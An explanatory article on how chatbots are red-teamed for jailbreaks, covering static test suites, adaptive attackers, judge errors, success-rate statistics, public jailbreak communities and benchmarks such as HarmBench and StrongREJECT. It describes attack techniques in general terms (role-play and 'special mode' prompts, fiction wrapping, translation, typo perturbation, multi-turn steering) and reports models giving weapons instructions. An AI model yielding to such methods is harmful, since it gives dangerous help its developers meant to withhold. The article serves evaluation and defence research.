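# Testing chatbots against jailbreaks before release: fixed test suites and adaptive attackers

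## What a jailbreak test measures

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets an AI system to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Companies train their chatbots to decline requests for things like malware or weapons, then try to get past that training before release. This is called red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures. Some testers use a static suite, a set of attack prompts or harmful requests that they choose before the test and run unchanged on every system. Others use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises its attack based on the defence's design or responses.

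Testers usually report the percentage of their attacks that succeeded, such as 1% for a chatbot about to be released. If a competent person confirms that the chatbot gave the forbidden help in any of those attacks, then a jailbreak exists. A low percentage, or zero, is harder to interpret. It means that these attackers, with this much effort, mostly or wholly failed against this configuration of the system, as far as the judge of the responses could tell. Changing the attackers, their effort, the configuration or the judge can each move the figure by tens of percentage points.

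### The system under test

Few users interact with a model on its own. The company that builds an application adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before the user's first message. It may also add documents retrieved to help with the question, tools such as e-mail or a web browser, and classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs, outputs or internal activations and block what they flag. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the tested system as L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is the configuration, which includes the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is). The result of a jailbreak test applies to one configuration and may not hold for another.

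Jailbreaks also differ from prompt injections in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, while in a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to turn the system against its own user or operator. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly extract content that is dangerous to the public, while injections aim at particular users, for instance by stealing their data or sending e-mail in their name. A chatbot that reads only its user's messages has little exposure to injection, but one that can also browse the web needs both kinds of test.

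Some of the clearest figures on how configuration affects results come from prompt injection, which Anthropic tests with adaptive attackers separately for coding, computer use and browser use. According to VentureBeat, the company's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reported that safeguards for the later Opus 4.8 cut the success rate of single attempts in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. These figures don't apply to jailbreaks, but jailbreak results probably depend on configuration too. NeuralTrust, a vendor that sells security products in this area, says Anthropic's report on Opus 5 shows consistently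 better safety results with the system prompt from the company's own chat site than through the bare API. A business that builds on the API with its own system prompt therefore doesn't automatically get those better results.

### A hundred prompts and one persistent customer

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about orders, and its system prompt forbids it to promise discounts. A tester writes 100 prompts. In some she asks outright for a discount, in others she pleads hardship, and in others she claims to be the manager. She sends each prompt once, and the chatbot refuses all 100. A static suite like this costs little, and she can run it again after every update to compare results on the same prompts.

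Her colleague starts with the same blunt request and gets the same refusal, except that he reads it. The chatbot has added that it can explain the shop's price-match policy. He asks about the policy, then asks what his order would cost if the policy applied, then asks the chatbot to confirm that sum as the amount he will pay. It confirms. The shop has now promised a discount, though neither of them has used the word since that first refusal. None of the 100 prompts contained this route, because the route came out of the chatbot's own reply. (Even for attacks that resemble those on the list, 100 refusals leave room for a small failure rate.)

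Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute used prompt injection to try to hijack an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest ready-made attack in their test framework succeeded 11% of the time. The team then developed attacks for this particular model on a random subset of tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back. Success rose to 81%, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. The ready-made attacks had made the model look much safer than it was, and the higher rate was not just a result of tailoring the new attacks to the tasks used in the final test.

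### What the attacker sees and spends

How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on what they can see after a failed attempt. Nasr and colleagues separate three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift any output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. With black-box access to output scores, the attacker can't see the model's internals but can see the probability it gave to each possible next word, and so can tell whether a failed attempt came close to working. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the reply, as an ordinary customer does. The shop's second tester needed only this level of access.

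The attack budget is the limit on the queries, computing time or expert hours an attacker may use. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find one short string of 20 word fragments. They put no tight limit on computing power in their own tests, and they assume, as security researchers generally do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. In their view, a defence does not provide security in any strong sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for the claim that a defence is robust. A company deciding on a release may also reasonably ask how much effort a jailbreak takes and who would make that effort, and a test with an unlimited budget does not show this.

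The budget also affects which attack appears most effective. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each. On one model, Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 32% for an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction. But the rewriting attack used up to 25 responses per request, while the fiction attack used one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

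### The judge

A jailbreak test needs a judge to decide whether each response counts as a successful attack. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and a careless choice can ruin the measurement. Nguyen and colleagues scored their attacks in several ways. The crudest method counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic worked in 96.0% of cases. When a language model scored the answers for how specific and convincing they were, the figure was 2.7%. The researchers then read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

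Correcting for each judge's overall strictness would not work, because a judge can be stricter than another on one attack and more lenient on a different one. In the same experiment, a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored the translation attack at 62.7% but the fictional-scenario attack at zero, while the language model scored the fictional-scenario attack at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against independent human labels, so we can tell from their figures that the judges disagree, but not which one is right.

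Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem as an equation. In the simplest case, with one try per goal, testers should expect to measure a success rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, jailbreaks truly succeed on half the goals for each of two chatbots, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Testers would still measure 46% for one chatbot and 60% for the other, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

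The list of goals can also be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about politics that an earlier study had treated as forbidden, and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so answering those two would not be a failure.

### Counting attempts and counting goals

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which the attack succeeds, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose testers pursue 50 goals with 20 tries each, and 30 of the 1,000 tries succeed. The ASR per attempt is 3%. The ASR per goal is 6% if all 30 successes fall on three goals, and 60% if they fall on 30 different goals. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published rates mostly count goals, despite the name. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*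 (2025) calculates the rate for one attack at a time, running it repeatedly in fresh conversations to see how reliably it works. Neither the per-attempt nor the per-goal rate reflects severity, since both count a trick that elicits one answer the same as a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests.

Counting by goals rewards persistence, and the arithmetic is short. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

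1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. At p = 0.1%, it is still about 26% after 300 tries, a number an attacker can easily reach with a script.

Some published comparisons give one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study sampled 392 responses per goal for its own method and kept the best one, but sampled only one response for the rival. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

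Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to answer it, even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests in plain words to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model. With one response per request, their language-model judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, the same judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request every time. The model was small and ran at an ordinary temperature setting, and the figure can't be assumed to hold for current commercial systems.

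### Why real tries depart from the formula

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the chance that at least one of k attempts at a single goal succeeds, if the attempts are independent and p is the same for each. Using an average success rate as p generally gives the wrong answer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. With p = 4.7%, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

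One reason is that some goals are harder to reach than others. If ten of 100 goals yield on 10% of tries and the other 90 never yield, the average p is 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has reached ten goals instead of the 63 given by the formula. CAISI saw something like this when it repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have reached practically 100% if the tasks had been equally difficult. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case. For any single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula requires. The average of that chance over many prompts can shrink much more slowly, because a few prompts with a tiny p need a very large number of tries to succeed.

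In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 tries per goal to fit a distribution across goals of p, the chance that a single try succeeds. From this they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival at one try but better at 15. Their method assumes that tries at the same goal are independent and that p stays constant.

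With a live attacker, it isn't safe to assume that tries are independent or that p stays constant. Ten near-copies of one prompt tend to fail together, and within a conversation the model processes its earlier refusals along with each new prompt. The operator may suspend the account or fix the weakness, which lowers p. An adaptive attacker raises p by finding better approaches. Suppose the shop's second tester begins with approaches that work once in 1,000 tries. After 20 tries, he has a 2% chance of having succeeded. Then he notices the price-match policy and switches to an approach that works three times in ten. Five more tries bring his overall chance to about 84%. With p held at its starting value, the formula would have given 2.5% for the same 25 tries.

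For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues ask testers to report successes as a curve against the number of attempts. Published results now sometimes include at least two points on such a curve. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives figures for prompt injection in which attackers had a 0.2% probability of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, their probability of succeeding within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

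## How soon users break chatbots after launch

A company's testers have a budget and a deadline, but once a chatbot is public, anyone can attack it for as long as they like, and many people do it for fun. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Fortune (2023) reported on Jailbreak Chat, a website where Alex Albert collected jailbreak prompts from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could add their own prompts and vote on which ones worked. Albert said that getting an answer the chatbot would otherwise refuse to give was like unlocking the next level of a video game.

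*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the prompts that people shared during ChatGPT's first year. The title comes from an early jailbreak, DAN for short, that tells the chatbot to play a character with no rules. The models in the study are long out of date, so its success rates no longer apply to current chatbots, but it shows in detail how public jailbreaks spread and how long they last.

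### A year of shared prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, using three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in a place meant for jailbreaks.

To check these labels, three people independently sorted a random sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. This shows that people can recognise a jailbreak prompt, but not how often the original tags were right. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the data in *JailbreaksOverTime*, called the labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand, so 1,405 is best read as a rough count.

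Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days. One Discord user refined 36 prompts over 250 days, moving on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out. The users who kept revising were adaptive attackers, and everyone who copied their prompts benefited from their work without adapting anything themselves.

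The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 groups, 11 of which had nine or more prompts. Techniques varied by group and included role-play, claiming that the chatbot was in a special mode with extra permissions, and placing the request inside a fictional world. The researchers then built a static test suite from these attacks, which other people had developed adaptively, by taking five prompts from each of the 11 large groups, 55 in all. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, then put every question to six models with every prompt five times, producing 107,250 responses per model.

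On GPT-3.5, the 55 prompts succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on average, and 15 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Five exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Less popular prompts worked nearly as well, with a random sample of 129 from the smaller groups averaging 64.4% on GPT-3.5.

These figures have to be compared with a baseline, because GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy covered political campaigning, legal advice and financial advice, but the model answered most questions on these topics when asked directly. Jailbreaks even lowered its answer rate on campaigning questions, from 96.7% to 89.6%. Their effect is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where the success rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with the average prompt and 100% with the best one.

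Another language model, ChatGLM, judged whether each response answered the question. The researchers checked its judgments against their own labels on 400 responses and found that it caught 92.4% of the real successes. By the equation in the previous section, such a judge should report a success rate of at most about 92.4%, even for an attack that always works. It reported more than 95% for 15 prompts, so its error rate must have varied between prompts. The best prompts clearly worked very often, but the difference between 95% and 99% in this study probably means little.

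### How long a jailbreak lasts

The oldest of the five strongest prompts had been online for more than 240 days. A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also ran the prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Average success was 68.5% on the 1 March 2023 version, 67.1% on the 13 June version and 10.3% on the 6 November version. The popular jailbreaks therefore seem to have worked for much of the year, through at least one update, before most of them stopped working at around the same time.

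The November version even refused to add one and one when the question was placed inside an old jailbreak prompt. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves, so they tried rewording them. The crudest method, adding random typos to 5% of the words, raised average success from 10.3% to 38.8%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Beating the original prompt's score usually took fewer than ten rewrites. The update did help, since 38.8% is still well below the earlier 68.5%, but a tester who only reran the original 55 prompts would have greatly overestimated its effect.

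Piet and colleagues studied the same problem from the defender's side, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own decisions, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This suggests that most new public jailbreaks in 2023 resembled older ones. However, they left out multi-turn conversations and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the classifier. They also simulated part of the timeline by drawing prompts from Jailbreak Chat in proportion to users' votes, so some of the change they measured was in which prompts were popular.

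*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million real conversations. In the one large dataset with usable dates, users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Shen and colleagues, however, saw almost no improvement in the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Both results could be right, because Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful when software scored both the user and the chatbot as toxic. That rule counts an exchange of insults as a jailbreak but misses cases where a chatbot writes malware in response to a polite request.

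Unlike public jailbreak reports, their data include failed attempts. Users wrote toxic messages in roughly 110,000 conversations, and the chatbot's replies were toxic too in about a third of those.

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial models against 198 attacks that online communities shared between January and May 2025. The attacks transferred between models only to a limited extent, and psychological manipulation worked significantly better than technical tricks. Within some model architectures, more capable models were more vulnerable.

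### From launch to first report

We can't use the prompts collected in *Do Anything Now* to date the first jailbreak of a given model. The earliest prompt in its DAN family dates from 8 January 2023, 39 days after ChatGPT's launch, but the paper itself cites a blog post titled *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. We have to rely on reports from the time to date a first jailbreak, and many of these come from security vendors with products to sell.

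OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and at least three security firms claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages by leading the model through a story. Tenable got similar instructions in four messages by asking gradually more specific questions. The third firm, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios.

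OpenAI told SC Media that it was continually improving its safeguards, but didn't dispute any particular claim in its published reply. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) dates the NeuralTrust and SPLX reports to 8 August. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* adds that NeuralTrust had needed two days to jailbreak Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released the month before.

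For GPT-6 Astra, even the launch date is hard to determine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces the release on 3 September 2026. But Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days". Ordinary users therefore got their first chance to attack the model after the official launch.

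| Release | Launch | First dated report | Who reported it | What they showed | Did the developer dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Same day | A blogger, whom Shen and colleagues cite | Jailbreaks in circulation, with no measured success rate | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Shen and colleagues later broke the launch version with shared prompts | Unknown |
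| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Within two days | NeuralTrust, a vendor, in SecurityWeek | A jailbreak; no success rate given | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, all vendors, in SC Media | Instructions for incendiary or explosive devices | No; OpenAI gave a general reply |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, in stages | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

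The table omits Claude Fable 5, whose disputed first days have their own section. In the three cases with a known interval, the first claim came within two days. The trade site Dataconomy says that over about a year and a half, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny broke nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days. So when a leading company launches a chatbot, somebody will probably claim a jailbreak that week. Three intervals and one trade site's account are too little evidence for a more precise estimate. The cases are also known partly because the jailbreaks came quickly. Failed attempts don't make the news, and nobody keeps a list of the models that people attacked without success.

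### Why a fast jailbreak may not mean a weak chatbot

How soon the first jailbreak is reported depends heavily on how many people try. Suppose each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of working. If 10,000 people each try once on launch day, the chance that they all fail is about one in 22,000. If only 50 people each try once on an equally robust but obscure chatbot, the chance that they all fail is about 95%. The obscure chatbot will probably look more secure, although a single attempt is equally likely to work on either.

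This also explains how a jailbreak could appear on the first day despite 5,000 hours of red-teaming, even if the testers were careful. They may have found the same weakness and judged it tolerable. In a single day, one person might spend ten minutes trying to break a chatbot, or a large group might spend thousands of hours. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute's tests, covered later, measure how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

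The dates can also be too late, because some attackers keep their prompts private. Shen and colleagues found a group of prompts that took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The people sharing them had asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. The first public report of prompts like these comes months after they first succeed.

A quick jailbreak of one model is also weak evidence that the next will break quickly. In 2023 the strongest ChatGPT prompts carried over to other developers' models, where the best prompt for each model succeeded at least 91% of the time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found less consistent results. Of 3,212 prompts, 4.7% worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models in the study, and 6.7% worked at most one time in ten on every model. The rest were either unreliable or worked on some models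 and not others. Reliable jailbreaks carried over least well between models built on different base models, the underlying models that developers train further.

### What a screenshot can prove

The usual evidence for a public jailbreak is a screenshot of one conversation. If genuine, it proves that the model gave that response once, but the same prompt can produce very different responses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten responses to each prompt and had a judge score them. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A genuine screenshot may therefore show a lucky attempt, and a developer who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal hasn't refuted the report.

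A screenshot of a jailbreak may not show which configuration the attacker used. NeuralTrust ran its trials on a model labelled "gpt-5-chat". SPLX gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% with no safety instructions in the system prompt and 57.1% with basic ones. The 13.6% score doesn't describe what a ChatGPT user would get.

Some reported jailbreaks are only leaks of the system prompt. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to print its system prompt learns the rules about discounts, and the shop may be embarrassed, but she hasn't obtained a discount or any help that the developer meant the model to refuse. The leaked prompt can still help an attacker plan a jailbreak.

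Even when the model gives forbidden help, the help may be wrong. The judge in *Do Anything Now* only had to decide whether a response answered the question, and some prompts told the model to make up an answer if it didn't have one, so invented instructions would have counted as successes. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), in which one AI system attacks another, has the same limitation, because some of the harmful answers were checked by hand but not all could be confirmed as accurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggests that nobody should assume the strongest models will give useless output when jailbroken. The next section returns to jailbreaks with useless output.

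How much a jailbreak shows also depends on the request. SecurityWeek describes Molotov cocktail instructions as a common test for proving a jailbreak, and they work well because any reader can see that the chatbot should have refused. The answer shows that a safeguard failed, but it adds almost nothing to what a would-be arsonist could already find out, since people knew how to make Molotov cocktails long before chatbots. It also doesn't show whether the same approach would work for a request about nerve agents, where a developer may have added stronger classifiers.

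Reporters at NBC News tried more dangerous requests. *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes their tests of four OpenAI models, which produced hundreds of responses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, these included detailed instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the reporters used a jailbreak that was already public. The models were o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and two that anyone can download, so the result doesn't cover the full GPT-5. This is stronger evidence than the vendor's Molotov cocktail example because the requests were far more serious and NBC had no security product to sell. A specialist would still need to assess whether the instructions would have helped anyone build a weapon, and compare them with what a determined person could find without a chatbot.

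Readers can also easily mistake repetition for confirmation. SC Media, SecurityWeek, heise online's *GPT-5 mixes cocktails* and the OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, all carried NeuralTrust's claim about GPT-5. All four reports describe the same experiment by one vendor.

### A shrinking public record

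Studies like *Do Anything Now* were possible because people posted their jailbreaks where researchers could collect them. Collecting them may be getting harder. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site, reported in December that Reddit had banned its ChatGPT jailbreak community, that GitHub was removing repositories, and that displaced users were filling Discord servers. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes research by Open Measures, a threat intelligence firm, that found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. If the time between a chatbot's launch and the first public report of a jailbreak grows, the cause could be better safeguards or attackers no longer posting where outsiders can see.

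## Fixed test suites: HarmBench and its successors

Public jailbreak reports are hard to compare because each attacker chooses their own request, prompt and definition of success. Researchers who built automated attacks had the same problem. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attacks were strongest. To replace these set-ups, they built HarmBench, a benchmark, or test that everyone runs in the same way.

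### How HarmBench works

HarmBench contains 510 "behaviours", each describing something harmful that a model should refuse to do. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote the behaviours by hand, using the summary as a guide. They removed or changed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. Encryption code, for example, is useful for ransomware but also for ordinary security software.

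Of the 510 behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material and 110 come with an image. The background material makes answers harder to find elsewhere. In a small check with a ten-minute limit, one of the researchers found answers on Google for half of a sample from AdvBench, an older dataset, but for none of the 20 sampled requests with background material. The team set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and kept 410 for the final test. Researchers are not supposed to tune systems on those 410, but the behaviours are public, so the rule depends on researchers' honesty.

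A test has three steps. First, an attack method takes each behaviour and generates test cases, which are the actual prompts. It may insert the request into a ready-made template, have another language model rewrite it, or use gradients to search for a string that gets past the refusal. Next, the target model responds to each test case with up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Finally, a classifier decides whether each response shows the behaviour. For a behaviour y and N test cases, the attack success rate is

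ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(x_i), y),

where x_i is a test case, f(x_i) is the model's response, and c is 1 if the classifier counts a success and 0 if not. Earlier papers had let models write responses of different lengths, and that choice alone could change the ASR by up to 30%.

The model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should get the same response. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it misses the kind of failure Nguyen and colleagues found by repeating requests.

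The classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers trained for the job. It counts an attack as successful if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even if it writes malware that doesn't run, because the researchers wanted to measure safeguards separately from skill. Copyright has a stricter test, in which software checks whether the response contains the protected text.

In the first comparison, the researchers ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. A good result against one attack may therefore only mean that the tester picked an attack the model happens to resist. Robustness differed a lot between model families, but within a family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers concluded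 that training matters far more than size.

### Fixed goals and fixed prompts

HarmBench fixes the goals but not the prompts, so an attack can adapt to each target, and researchers can run new attacks on the same goals. A fixed list of attack prompts is much more limited, since it only tests whether those particular prompts still work.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful goals and a public store of the exact prompts that different attacks produced for them. One attack, AIM, the most popular template on Alex Albert's Jailbreak Chat website, succeeded on 90% of the goals with Vicuna but on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against such a well-known prompt.

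They also tried an attack that starts from a carefully written template and randomly changes some added text, keeping changes that make a harmful answer more likely. On the same 100 goals, it succeeded 90% of the time against Llama 2 and 78% against GPT-4. A tester who used only AIM would have thought both models were very hard to jailbreak.

Stored prompts are also a weak test of a new defence. On Vicuna, a filter that blocks improbable text cut the success rate of GCG, a gradient attack, from 80% to 3%. But GCG had produced those prompts to attack Vicuna without the filter. Chao and colleagues note that replaying them gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because one who knew about the filter could search for prompts that pass it. Nasr and colleagues later attacked twelve published defences in this way, as the next section describes.

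JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful goal with a harmless request on the same topic. Without any added defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. Llama 2's resistance to three of the four attacks may come partly from refusing too many requests of any kind. The benchmark's maintainers flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, which is a very lenient limit for a product.

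### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

An earlier study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many judges at the time counted any response that didn't refuse as a success.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that a judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. A language model then scores each response by the formula

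score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To check this judge and seven others, five people rated 1,361 responses for how far the jailbreak had succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average. A language model that only spotted refusals was 0.35 too high, and three others that judged harmfulness were between 0.15 and 0.23 too high. The StrongREJECT judge and HarmBench's classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average.

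HarmBench's classifier did worse when Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 other examples, agreeing with human experts on 78.3% and wrongly flagging 26.8% of the responses that weren't jailbreaks. Many of those mistakes came from 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Llama Guard, a model that developers use as a safety filter, missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as their judge, which agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the examples.

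Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make models worse at answering. A normal model may give a poor answer because it is partly refusing, so they ran two experiments in which refusal would play no role. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreak techniques to the forbidden questions and gave the results to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. In the second, they applied the techniques to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the techniques best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers.

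This was only a tendency, as two techniques in which one language model rewrites the requests sent to another still got useful answers. The effect may also be weaker in newer models, given the results of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* in the previous section.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released a first version of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than on plain requests. The *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results page omits the models' names, so buyers couldn't use it to choose a model. MLCommons also warned that its judge made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

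The October 2026 version does name the eight models it tested, all of them open-weight. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They then rewrote the requests using known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

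Results varied widely around the average. For requests about violent crime, unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a very good result on plain requests was little guide to the result under attack. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and small changes to the text mostly got them 12% to 15% of the time. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given responses that the judge misread.

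The judge is the biggest problem. According to Maple and colleagues, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the equation in the first section, the measured rate should then be

0.836 × α + 0.379 × (1 − α),

where α is the true share of unsafe responses. Even if a model never gave an unsafe response (α = 0), the judge would report 37.9%. But the benchmark's average under attack was 18.65%, which no value of α can produce. The judge must therefore have been more accurate at recognising safe responses in the benchmark than in the human-labelled set that the team used to calibrate it. We don't know its real error rate in the benchmark, and a resilience gap of 3.3 points, like the one for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, could easily come from the judge.

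Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are not precise. They grade models relative to a reference model, which helps if the judge makes the same mistakes on both, but Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a judge's mistakes may differ between models.

| Suite | Harmful goals | Attack prompts | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | Each attack generates its own | A specially trained Llama 2 13B, plus a text-matching test for copyright | Share of test cases that succeed |
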